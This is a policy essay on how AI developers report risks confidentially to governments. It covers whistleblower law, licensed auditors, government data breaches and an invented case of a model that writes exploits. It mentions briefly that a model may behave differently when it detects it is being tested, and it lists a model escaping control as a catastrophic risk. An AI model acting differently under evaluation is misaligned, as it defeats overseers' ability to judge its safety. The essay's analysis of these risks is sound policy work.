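The new rules did not stop Ranbaxy, then one of India's largest drug companies, from inventing data. In 2004 World Health Organization inspectors found irregularities at an outside laboratory that had tested some of Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs. A senior Ranbaxy executive, Rajinder Kumar, asked an engineer, Dinesh Thakur, to check the company's other data. Thakur's team found invented or unreliable data behind more than 200 products. Kumar took the findings to a board committee, but the company did not tell the FDA, and both men eventually resigned.

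In August 2005 Thakur wrote to the FDA under a false name. The agency inspected two Ranbaxy factories in early 2006, and federal agents searched the company's American headquarters a year later. In September 2008 the FDA blocked imports of more than 30 of Ranbaxy's drugs, and in 2009 it applied the integrity policy to one of the factories. In 2013 the company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to several felonies, and Ranbaxy paid $500 million in all. Thakur received about $48 million under a law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government.

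Companies evidently do not always stop misleading a regulator once they know it is examining them. Ranbaxy's guilty plea covered false dates for tests of how long its drugs kept. In annual reports filed in 2006 and 2007, after the first inspections had begun, the company told the FDA that it had run these tests months apart. It had in fact run some of them on the same day or within a few days of each other. According to the Justice Department, KKR submitted altered documents months after investigators had started examining its filings.

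An AI company could copy Vitarine by testing one version of a model, with extra safeguards, and releasing another. The equivalent of a stored drug sample would be a sealed copy of the weights, or at least a hash of them that inspectors could compare with the released version. Reanalysis could work better for AI than for drugs. The FDA can't easily repeat a clinical trial, but a regulator with access to a model and enough computing power could rerun many tests within days. The main limitation is that a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

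The integrity policy is harder to copy because it works only on companies that need the regulator's approval. California's Cal OES has no pending applications to freeze if it discovers that a developer lied. Lawmakers could instead require a developer caught making a false statement to give the agency direct access to its test logs for a few years.

### What California protects employees for reporting

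Thakur could expose Ranbaxy because he had seen both the real data and what the company told regulators. An AI company's staff may be in the same position, and California's SB 53 is meant to make it safer for them to speak. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a frontier developer cannot lawfully retaliate against any employee for reporting a suspected violation of the law, including SB 53 itself. An employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company hid an incident or skipped an internal-use summary is therefore protected if they tell the state.

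Fewer people can safely report a danger that breaks no law. The Act protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A court might read this definition to include everyone who works on information security, or only a small safety team. The Act does not cover contractors or outside evaluators, although developers often rely on them to test models.

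The danger must also reach the Act's threshold for catastrophic risk, which is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It must come from a model's help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, from certain crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits largely on its own, or from a model escaping control. A cyberattack that a human directs the model to carry out does not qualify, however large it is. An employee who knew about the Hugging Face hack before OpenAI disclosed it would have had to argue that the hack showed a risk on this scale, or identify a law the company had broken.

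Covered employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report and tell the board about reports every quarter. If a developer retaliates, the state can fine it only $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for such a company. But the employee can also sue for damages, and the law makes retaliation easier to prove.

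The state may still have trouble acting on a report, even one that an employee risked their career to send. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if no law has been broken, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

### Federal proposals and trade secrets

Section 113 of the draft Great American AI Act, by Obernolte and Trahan, would protect contractors and former staff as well as employees. A person who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay, and employers couldn't use a contract to take these rights away. However, the section would protect only reports of violations of federal law. It would cover an employee who revealed that a developer had concealed an incident, which section 111 would make unlawful, but not one who warned that a model was dangerous when the developer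 had broken no federal law.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a separate bill in May 2025 that would fill that gap. It would also protect reports that a company had failed to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Congress ought to settle this before it overrides state law, because a developer could argue that the Great American AI Act's block on state laws about model development applies to SB 53's protection for reporting dangers. Employees might then lose the only law that covers those warnings.

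A law that protects employees from dismissal does not necessarily allow them to hand over trade secrets. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer. They must do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer could therefore give the government a training log that proved the company had lied in a required report. The immunity would not apply if the log revealed only a dangerous but lawful capability.

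SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making protected reports. It is less clear whether this would defeat a separate trade-secret lawsuit. For now, employees would be safer describing the danger in general terms and letting officials obtain the technical details from the company.

Secrecy agreements can discourage people from speaking up even if a court would refuse to enforce them. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to accept broad secrecy terms and a ban on criticising the company, or lose shares they had already earned. It apologised and dropped the terms after they became public. The Institute for Law & AI recommends an official reporting channel that can handle sensitive information securely. It warns against protecting every disclosure, because a company could then obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring the competitor's staff. A sensible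 compromise would extend the federal immunity only to reports of serious danger made through that channel.

### Licensed auditors in the draft Act

Auditors can examine a developer's records without waiting for an employee to come forward. Section 112 of the draft would create independent verification organisations, private auditors licensed by CAISI. Each large frontier developer would have to retain one within a year of enactment and twice a year afterwards. The auditor would check whether the developer was following the law and its own safety framework, and judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough.

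The draft defines "good enough" to mean that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with agreed standards. There is no agreed method for weighing a medical breakthrough against a small chance of a pandemic, so two honest auditors could examine the same model and disagree.

The developer would have to give the auditor access to unredacted records, systems and staff on request, although it could impose narrow security and confidentiality restrictions. The auditor would have to report any significant limit on what it saw. The auditor's responsible official would sign a statement that the report was accurate, left out nothing important and complied with the rules, and that the auditor was qualified and had no conflict of interest.

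Between audits, the auditor would also have to tell CAISI within seven days if new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding. The developer would then have another seven days to submit a response, along with the auditor's signed opinion on whether the developer's planned actions were adequate. This could fix a serious weakness of periodic reports, since a model can change substantially the week after an audit.

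### Who pays, who reads and what follows

The draft does not say who pays the auditor. Since the developer has to "retain" one, the developer presumably chooses and pays the auditor. Before licensing auditors, CAISI would require them to disclose their funding and prove their independence from the AI industry. But an auditor that depends on a few developers for most of its income would still have a reason to keep them happy.

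Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were about 80 per cent less likely than ordinary auditors to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The trial combined several changes, so it can't isolate the effect of who pays, but Congress could copy the whole package, with CAISI assigning auditors and paying them from a levy on developers.

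The draft has auditors send their reports directly to CAISI, so the developer could not hide a bad one. State attorneys general could opt in to receive copies. The reports and supporting material would be exempt from FOIA, and the section does not require anyone to publish them, so few people would know if an auditor was consistently lenient. The draft lets CAISI order another audit to reproduce the findings, which could partly make up for this.

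A bad finding would not automatically stop a release. If the auditor found that a developer had broken its own safety framework, the Justice Department could seek the daily fines in section 111. If the auditor found that the framework itself was inadequate, the developer would have to say what it had done or planned to do, but section 112 does not directly require it to make the recommended changes. CAISI's regulations could perhaps add that requirement. The section's fines also do not cover failing to respond to a seven-day alert, although the Attorney General could ask a court to order a response.

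If a failure to comply posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor would have to refer it to prosecutors within seven days. The auditor would face little financial risk for missing a danger, because the draft protects licensed auditors from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had audited. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This protection may persuade more firms to do the work, but the fear of lawsuits is a large part of what makes other auditors careful. The main penalty for a careless audit would be losing the licence, which CAISI would have to revoke if models the auditor had approved turned out to be inadequately safeguarded.

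### The White House accord

While the draft is pending in Congress, the White House has obtained a voluntary promise of audits. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord in September 2026 with four commitments but no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed to deadlines in early December with an administration task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

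By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The companies have promised to hire auditors but have set no date for finishing an audit. They will presumably choose and pay the auditors themselves. The list of deadlines also omits whether the government will see the results and what a company must do if they are bad. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a narrow review that only its directors would read.

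The accord may still be worth having, since it could give auditors experience before a law requires audits. Its value will depend mostly on the contracts between the companies and their auditors. A good contract would give the auditor access to models used internally, let the auditor report directly to officials, and prevent the company from dismissing the auditor over an unfavorable finding. The companies could publish those terms without revealing anything about their models.

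### Who caught what

| Case | Who noticed first | What then confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| KKR's TalentNeuron filing | Officials who saw how few documents it contained | A second filing and a subpoena |
| KKR's Emsi filing | Nobody until after the deal closed | The investigation into KKR's other filings |
| Facebook and WhatsApp | The public, through WhatsApp's own announcement | A Commission investigation |
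| Generic drug bribery | Mylan, a competitor | Congressional and criminal investigations |
| Ranbaxy | WHO inspectors at an outside laboratory, then an employee | FDA inspections and a criminal investigation |

Officials reading a file were the first to notice the problem in only one of these five cases. They were much better at proving a fraud once somebody had told them where to look. Auditors caught none of the five, although financial and safety auditors have caught problems elsewhere. Five well-known scandals are not a fair sample, and they don't show how many false reports went unnoticed.

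Employees are especially important for checking confidential reports on internal AI models, because few other informed people can read them. But employees can recognise a false report only if they know what it contains. A law could require a developer to show each filing to the people who ran the tests it describes, and let them attach a dissent that managers could not remove. This would add no outside readers, so it would reduce secrecy only slightly, and a dissent would give officials an early sign of where to inspect.

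## Can governments keep what they are told?

Officials may need test logs, internal documents and access to the model itself to check a confidential report, and anything they collect can leak. Hackers and dishonest staff have stolen companies' secrets from governments, and officials have exposed others by mistake. Governments can also lawfully pass information to officials whom the company never expected to read it.

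### The theft of vaccine files

In late 2020, the European Medicines Agency was assessing the first Covid-19 vaccines. Attackers sent selected employees emails that seemed to come from colleagues and installed software that let the attackers read the agency's email, according to *Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine data modification and leak (2020)*, an entry in the cyber defence centre CCDCOE's collection of incidents. Logging in also required a code from a phone app. The attackers found an email with the token that sets up the app for a new user and used it to generate valid codes on their own device. They reportedly went unnoticed for more than a month. People close to the investigation blamed Russian and Chinese intelligence agencies.

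The second check failed because the agency had emailed the token, so anyone reading its email could get past both checks. A frontier AI regulator could avoid this by giving each user a physical security key in person.

According to EMA's 2021 annual report, the breach was limited to one IT application but included some documents belonging to other organisations. RAPS (2021) reports that Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna acknowledged that the attackers had accessed documents from their vaccine applications. The attackers then posted some of the material online, including EMA's internal emails about the vaccines. In January 2021, EMA warned that the attackers had manipulated some of the correspondence "in a way which could undermine trust in vaccines". The individual emails were authentic, but the attackers had combined material from different mailboxes and added titles.

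One leaked email, discussed in *SARS-CoV-2*, a review of vaccine research, raised a real concern because the share of intact RNA in Pfizer's vaccine had fallen from around 78 per cent in trial batches to 55 per cent in the proposed commercial batches. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) judged the vaccine's quality acceptable, but the leak publicised the concern without that conclusion. An AI regulator's files would contain similar unresolved doubts about a model. EMA could at least point the public to its published assessments, whereas an agency that publishes nothing would have little to cite in response to a misleading leak.

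The attack did not delay the vaccine reviews. Afterwards the agency strengthened its security and began a three-year improvement plan. Its insurance covered all of its costs but could not restore the confidentiality of the leaked documents.

### The chemical security breach

From 2007, American plants holding certain dangerous chemicals had to tell the federal government what they stored, where their security was weak and how they planned to protect the site. The cybersecurity agency CISA kept these reports in an online system. On 23 January 2024, an attacker broke into an Ivanti device that gave users remote access to the system. Four days earlier, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect their Ivanti devices against known flaws.

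The attacker installed a web shell, a program for running commands on a machine remotely, and used it several times over two days. CISA (2024) told companies that it had found no evidence that the attacker had taken data or got beyond the device. The agency had encrypted the files and kept the keys where the attacker could not reach them. This contrasts with the European case, because encryption protects stored files from someone who breaks into a system but not from someone who logs in as an employee entitled to read them.

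CISA took the system offline on 26 January but did not send companies its formal notice until 20 June. It had never collected addresses for the people whom companies had submitted for terrorism checks, so it asked the companies to notify them. SC Magazine reports that more than 100,000 people may have been affected and that CISA promised to make technical upgrades before bringing the system back online. Grassley (2025) was still pressing the agency about the breach the following March.

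A frontier developer could not wait five months for such a notice. If an attacker might have read a report on how to defeat a model's safeguards, the developer would need to change the safeguards that day. An AI statute should require the agency to warn the developer within a day or two, even if the agency does not yet know whether the attacker copied anything.

The agency also held more data than it needed. Congress had let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023, six months before the attack, but the system still held sixteen years of submissions. A duty to delete, like the one in the EU's AI Act, would have left less data for the attackers to steal.

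### The chemist who traded on drug approvals

Cheng Yi Liang, a chemist at the FDA from 1996, could look up confidential information about pending drug applications in an agency database. For several years he used that information to trade drug companies' shares, buying before good news and selling, or betting on a fall, before bad news. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, he traded ahead of 27 announcements about 19 companies and gained more than $3.6 million in profits and avoided losses.

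FDA rules already barred him from owning such shares. He traded through accounts in other people's names, including his elderly mother's, and left the income off his disclosure forms. Investigators eventually installed software on his work computer that recorded his screen. The recordings showed him looking up a drug shortly before the accounts bought its maker's shares. He pleaded guilty in 2011 and was sentenced to five years in prison in 2012.

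That spring, mainly in response to reports about trading by its own members, Congress passed a law stating expressly that federal employees may not trade on what they learn at work. The law also required senior officials to report their trades within 45 days. Liang was too junior to be covered by that rule, and he had lied on the forms he did have to file.

His case is a warning about AI reports because he only had to know whether the news was good. He did not have to copy a document or tell anyone what it said. An official who learns that a model has failed a safety test could also profit without revealing anything about the model, perhaps by trading shares of the developer's cloud provider.

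### California's donor forms

California used to require charities that raised money there to send the Attorney General a federal tax form naming their largest donors. The state promised to keep the names confidential. Two conservative groups, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation and the Thomas More Law Center, sued, saying their donors would face threats if the names got out.

During the case, the Foundation found that staff had mistakenly posted nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms on the Attorney General's public website. It found dozens of them the day before the trial. An expert for the Foundation also found that changing one digit in a web address gave access to hundreds of thousands of confidential documents. The office tightened its procedures, but the trial judge did not believe the forms would stay private.

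In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down California's requirement that charities give the state their donors' names. The majority held that a state must tailor such a demand narrowly to its needs, even if it keeps the names from the public. California collected the forms from tens of thousands of charities every year, but over a decade its investigators had used them in only five of about 540 cases. It could have asked for a form when it suspected a particular charity. The majority added that the state's promises of confidentiality were "not worth much". California has since stopped collecting the forms.

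The ruling rests on the freedom to join with others for a cause, so it does not directly protect a company's safety tests. Poor security was only part of the reasoning, and the demand would probably have failed even if the state had never posted a form. But a developer could use the same facts to argue instead that the government was unlawfully compelling it to speak. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that the state probably could not make online businesses write confidential reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful content.

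A law on frontier models would be easier to defend than the donor rule because only a few companies would have to file, officials would read every report, and they could not ask later about a danger they had never heard of. It would be easier still to defend if it required companies to report test results and incidents instead of opinions. Spending on security would also help the defence, because a developer could use a record of careless storage to show that the promised secrecy was unreliable.

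Careless disclosure in California did not end with the ruling. In 2022 the Attorney General's department accidentally exposed personal details of about 192,000 people who had applied to carry concealed guns. The same department is one of the places where AI company employees can report dangers under SB 53.

### How often secrets get out

Four famous failures are weak evidence of the usual risk, because nobody reports on files that stay safe. In almost five decades of US merger filings, no theft on the scale of the European one is publicly known. The chemical security system ran for over sixteen years before its known breach, and Liang was one dishonest employee in an agency of thousands.

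Broader counts of security incidents are hard to interpret. US federal agencies reported 32,211 in fiscal year 2023 and classed 11 as major. The total includes cases where employees broke rules on computer use, and it omits intrusions that agencies never noticed. There seems to be no published figure for the share of confidential company filings that reach someone who shouldn't have them.

A low average rate of theft across government files could understate the risk to a frontier AI regulator, which would hold very few files, almost all of them worth stealing. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and took 157 companies' earnings announcements before publication, which traders used to make more than $4 million. The system was receiving about 1.7 million filings a year, so the hackers took roughly one in 5,000 of those that arrived while they had access, but they picked the valuable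 ones.

The risk also grows with the number of offices holding a copy and the time they keep it. Suppose, for illustration, that each office has a 2 per cent chance of losing a file in any year, and that the risks are independent. If one office keeps the file for five years, the chance that it loses the file is about 10 per cent. If six offices each keep a copy for five years, the chance that at least one loses it is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent.

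Developers lose secrets too, as Anthropic did with its draft post on Claude Mythos Preview, so the risk that matters for policy is the risk the government adds. A regulator that holds several companies' reports adds risk because an attacker who breaches it could take all of them at once. It also gives developers another excuse to write less down.

### White House access to CAISSI

Information can also spread without anyone breaking a rule. CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department, and developers signed their testing agreements with it on that basis. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026) summarised a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months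 earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

In November two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that staff at the US centre for AI safety had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries the story, also reports that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said in a statement that the president had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", his term for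 work on AI, and had commissioned a report on the risks.

Neither account says that White House staff have read a developer's confidential file. There are also sensible reasons for closer contact. If a test shows that a model can hack into power stations, the president's advisers need to know quickly. Supporters also think the centre could gain influence and perhaps money. Critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings to please the industry.

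The word "informally" is the more worrying part, because an informal transfer leaves it unclear who may see what. A formal transfer would produce an order that Congress could read, and developers could ask whether the old promises still applied. FOIA exemptions offer little help, because they do not stop one federal official from showing a file to another.

Developers may also soon disclose more information. On 9 October, the president's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

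### Washington's request about British tests

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), citing Politico, reports that in September Cairncross's office had already asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story. Anthropic did not give UK AISI its new Mythos 5.1 model. It said the model was available only to American organisations and that it was working with the US government to give partners at home and abroad access as quickly as possible.

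The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official told Politico that the US went first "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The first reason has some force, since a model that can find flaws in common software is safer if few people can use it until those flaws are fixed. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software and would stay exposed while they waited. A delay also wastes the time of a tester that has found serious faults in American models before. The officials did not claim that Britain had leaked anything.

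On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the request. The Straits Times could not immediately confirm this with the president's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic. Whether or not the reversal lasts, developers now know that their own government may object to who they share information with.

### Politics, rivals and changes of job

A president's staff could use confidential safety reports for political ends. They could leak a bad test result to punish a developer that had criticised the administration, or hold back a similar result about a friendly one. They might not need to leak anything, since a company that knows they have a bad result may become more cooperative.

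Tax law offers a partial remedy. After President Nixon's White House tried to use tax records against his opponents, Congress rewrote the secrecy rules in 1976. A president who wants a taxpayer's return must now personally sign a written request that names the taxpayer and gives a specific reason. The president must also report such requests to a congressional committee every quarter. A law on AI reports could require the same procedure, with an exception for urgent warnings. A determined president could still abuse the reports, but there would be a signed record of the request.

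An agency can also favour a developer's rival without intending to. Suppose a tester learns how one developer stopped its model from hiding mistakes, then meets the same problem at another company. The tester might suggest the fix to be helpful, but it may be a trade secret. The agency could allow testers to describe a weakness to other developers, but require a company's consent before they share its solution. The agency should also keep reports away from officials who buy AI for the government, because they negotiate with the same developers over price.

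Testers move between government and industry. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had earlier worked at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the body that became CAISI, later joined Anthropic. Neither move implies misconduct, and a testing body that hired nobody from the industry would know much less about frontier models. But people who have read several companies' confidential files still remember what they read when they join a competitor.

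American law mainly restricts how former officials deal with the government on behalf of a new employer. It doesn't generally stop a tester from working for a rival of the company whose model they tested. The Trade Secrets Act is also written for people who hold office when they disclose a secret, so it may not cover someone who has left. Ordinary trade secret law would cover them, but the developer whose model was tested would have to discover the misuse. Barring former testers from closely related research for six months or a year would reduce the danger, because AI methods go out of date quickly. The government would probably have to pay them during that time, or it would struggle to hire testers.

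### Keeping less, and watching who reads it

An access list should name each person and the reason they need access, instead of admitting a whole office. The developer should be able to see the list and object to anyone with a conflict of interest. Naming people would also settle the question about the White House, since officials would have to add an adviser to the list openly before showing that person a file. Different parts of a report need different lists, since the person who checks a company's incident dates doesn't need its exploit code.

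A log records who opened which file and when, but it is useful only if someone reads it, preferably someone outside the agency's chain of command, such as an inspector general. In Liang's case, a reviewer could have compared the log with sharp moves in share prices and asked why the same chemist kept opening those files. Logs work less well against a patient insider with a legitimate reason to open the files. Charles Littlejohn, a contractor for the US tax agency who leaked the tax records of thousands of wealthy people, wrote broad database searches to hide what he wanted and avoided the checks on large downloads. The agency should also limit how much any one person can search or copy.

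Governments have fewer files to protect if officials read training records or watch tests at the developer's office and take away only their conclusions. Britain used a version of this for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. From 2010, security-cleared staff supervised by British intelligence examined Huawei's equipment and source code at a centre in England that the company paid for. But in 2018 the centre's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance. Among other problems, the centre could not confirm that the code it inspected was the code running in British networks. AI inspectors could avoid that problem by comparing hashes of the inspected and deployed weights.

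With the same method, officials do not need to hold a model's weights. Someone who stole the weights would have the model itself, not just the information in a safety report, and could remove its safeguards and run it indefinitely. For most tests, officials only need to send the model prompts and read its answers. They can run deeper tests, such as retraining the model to see whether its safeguards survive, on the developer's computers. A sealed copy of the weights kept as evidence can also stay there while the agency holds its hash.

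Classified tests are the difficult case, because the government does not want the developer to see them. The two sides could use a locked room at the developer's site, with computers cut off from every network. The developer would load the weights, officials would load the tests, and only the results would leave. Both would then watch the storage drives being destroyed. This would be slower and more expensive than giving the government a copy of the weights, but the cost is small compared with that of training a frontier model. If Congress thinks the government may need the weights in an emergency, such as a developer losing control of its own systems, it should create a separate power to obtain them rather than let testers keep a copy just in case.

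## One frontier model report followed through a channel

An invented case shows how the rules of a confidential channel affect one another. A developer plans to release a new model in six weeks, and 500 of its engineers already use it to write code. On day 0, the developer's testers discover that the model can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working exploits for them.

While checking this result, the testers reread a report on a hacking test from two months earlier, which listed 4 successes in 40 attempts, or 10 per cent. But in 24 of those attempts the test software had crashed before the model could start, and staff had counted the crashes as failures. Excluding the crashes, the model had succeeded in 4 of 16 attempts, or 25 per cent. Managers had relied on the lower figure when they approved internal use, and the company had repeated it in its quarterly summary to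 California.

The company still intends to release the model on day 42. US law would require little of the company before then. California's incident rule doesn't apply because the model hasn't hurt anyone. The next quarterly summary may not be due until after the release, and the federal early-access scheme is voluntary.

### What triggers the first notice

Under a merger-style rule requiring 30 days' notice of a release, the company would have to file by day 12. If the rule also covered internal use, the company would have filed months ago, but the filing would have contained the wrong test result. Under drug-style regulation, the company would have needed permission for internal use, and would now be expected to file a safety report within 15 days. Officials who favour export licensing would ask whether any of the 500 engineers are foreign nationals, since June's controls on Anthropic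 covered its own foreign staff. With shielded sharing, the company would decide when to disclose. Supporters of publication would want it to announce the ability promptly, without identifying the flaws.

The discovery is a better trigger than the release, because the danger began when staff could use the model this way. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) recommends deadlines for such reports and points to two in American cybersecurity. A 2022 law gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report an incident, and federal agencies have one hour. Under a 72-hour limit, the first notice would be due on day 3. It need only name the model, describe the ability in a sentence or two, and identify who can use it. It should contain no exploit code.

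The 72 hours should start when a tester first records a working exploit. If they started when the company decided it was serious, managers could delay the notice by continuing to discuss the result.

The law also has to define which abilities count. Many of the 66 experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions were too vague. Vague definitions can lead nervous companies to report everything, while others report too little because they doubt the law's protections cover them. Several experts also warned that a trigger based on sudden jumps would miss a danger that grew in small steps. The true 25 per cent result might not have met the trigger two months ago, so the developer would need to file regular reports as well.

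### What goes in the full file

The company could have another week, until day 10, to send the full file. O'Brien and colleagues would have the company identify the model, list every test for dangerous abilities with the results, say who ran the tests and how extensive the testing was, and describe current and planned safeguards. The company would also state how much computing power the training took and where the computers were.

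That list might not reveal the crashed tests, because a company can list a result without showing how it counted failures. A drug-style rule would require the raw records of all 40 attempts, and the merger model would add the report that managers read before they approved internal use. The file should include both. An export-style application would add a list of users, which matters because 500 people have access. The company could leave out any of this under shielded sharing, but it would have to justify each omission to the public under publication.

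The two published designs differ on whether developers should report how a model was built. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, would give officials the model's architecture, data and training methods. O'Brien and colleagues would leave these out of the report because thieves could use them to build a competing system.

Leaving the recipe out seems better in this case. Nobody needs it to repair the flaws. Officials might want it to estimate how soon another country could train a similar model. But the computing power figure would give them a rough idea, and they could read the rest at the developer's office.

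### Different details for different recipients

Kolt and colleagues call their approach differential disclosure. They divide what a developer knows into three categories. Information on development and deployment, such as training methods and planned uses, goes only to government. Information on risks and harms and information on safeguards both go to government, other developers and independent experts.

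Developers may receive the shared categories only if they contribute reports, which gives each company a reason to join and stops others from benefiting without contributing. Experts must be able to keep the information secure and must know a relevant field well, especially one in which the government lacks knowledge. Government bodies also need good security and technical skill, as well as enough independence, staff and legal authority to act. Developers could send the most dangerous findings to only some agencies.

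In the hypothetical case, officials would receive everything. Competitors and experts would learn that the model could find and exploit flaws, and how the company had tested it and controlled access to it. They would not see the architecture, data or training methods.

The scheme faces three difficulties in this case. The first is that news of the ability could prompt competitors to speed up their own work, as in Ding's model. Sending reports only to government for the first few weeks would reduce this risk. Kolt and colleagues leave this option open by asking whether different recipients should receive reports at different times.

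Competitors would also learn about the crashed test, the company's most embarrassing fact, because Kolt and colleagues count failures of a company's internal procedures as information on safeguards. They suggest removing the company's name from damaging reports to developers and experts, but accept that readers may guess it from the tests described. Telling competitors that this kind of test software can crash and produce false failures would be enough for them to check their own.

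A safeguard can also be a trade secret. If the company trains a new filter to block exploit writing, other developers could use it for protection, but it is also a valuable technique. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge this overlap but do not draw an exact line between safeguards and trade secrets. The company could tell competitors how well the filter works without explaining how to build it.

The largest gap is that the people who maintain the flawed software, who need the details most urgently, are not among the recipients.

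### A coordinator between finders and defenders

O'Brien and colleagues fill that gap by adapting a practice from computer security, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. Their version has three roles. Finders, who may be developers, outside testers, government evaluators or independent researchers, discover a dangerous ability and report it to a coordinator, preferably a government office. The coordinator judges how urgent each report is and passes it on to defenders, including government agencies, AI companies and cloud providers, who act to reduce the danger.

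The coordinator would send each report to a standing group of agencies for that type of risk. The paper tentatively suggests that the cybersecurity agency CISA lead on hacking and the health department on biological weapons. No existing agency is an obvious choice to lead on models that act outside human control, so the coordinator would handle those reports itself. Reports of a threat to hundreds of lives would go to the president and the National Security Council.

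O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the office could handle between 100 and 1,000 reports with 15 staff and $8 million a year, and that most reports would at first come from five to ten companies. They considered several places to put it, including CISA, the Energy Department, and the Commerce Department's export control bureau and AI Safety Institute (later renamed CAISI). Companies might worry less about reporting to the institute because its parent agency is not a regulator, although June's export controls weakened that argument.

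The paper includes a scenario close to this one. A developer finds partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure and tells the coordinator. CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council, while the developer tightens its security. Agencies then use the model to find and repair flaws. A year later a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks achieve very little.

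Success in this invented scenario depends on the report being accurate and repairs being finished before the attack. O'Brien and colleagues say that defenders gain time only if attackers don't know about the ability or can't get a model that has it. Any of the 500 engineers could misuse the model or let an attacker into their account, so on day 0 the company should limit access to the few people testing the model and repairing flaws, without waiting for the coordinator.

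From day 3, the coordinator would tell CISA what the model can do. If the model has found 30 flaws in 30 programs, each maintainer would receive the details of the flaw in their own program. CISA would need the corrected success rate to judge the danger, but only the officials who check reports would need to know who miscounted.

The five views differ on who would receive the file. A merger-style law would name one or two federal agencies, while a drug-style law would name a single regulator and also require warnings to everyone testing the model. Export officials would share the file among several departments. Under shielded sharing, it would go to a body with no power to punish, and publication would eventually make most of it public. Under any of these views, the law should list the software maintainers and the states as possible recipients because of how courts read the merger clause.

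### What governments have taken up

No government appears to have adopted either design in full. The closest American counterpart to the coordinator is Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that President Trump's June order called for and the administration launched in July. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as a partnership between the White House, CISA, the Treasury and Defense departments, infrastructure companies and groups that maintain open-source software. Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs and does not order companies to make them.

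Gold Eagle deals with software flaws, which are only part of what O'Brien and colleagues proposed to cover. The company could send it the 30 flaws, but a report on the model's ability to find more would fall under the separate early-access framework. At launch, the administration had not said which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. A developer would want to know both before sending working exploits.

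Experts told Geller that the government had promised too much, although the programme could help organisations decide what to repair first (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026). By October, CISA had no visible part in the government's latest AI security project, according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). The 2024 paper proposed that CISA lead on hacking, but the agency now seems to have a smaller role.

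Other parts of the two designs have appeared separately. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange safety information under a private agreement, which resembles the reciprocal sharing Kolt and colleagues proposed. Under the draft Great American AI Act, compulsory incident reports would go to a single federal centre. Neither arrangement connects the developer, the agencies and the software maintainers in one process.

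### What officials may do with the file

Officials could use the company's file to repair software, restrict the model or punish the company for the false figure. A channel based on merger, drug or export regulation would allow all three. Shielded sharing would forbid at least the punishment, and perhaps the restriction. If the company had to publish the file, customers and investors could also use it in lawsuits.

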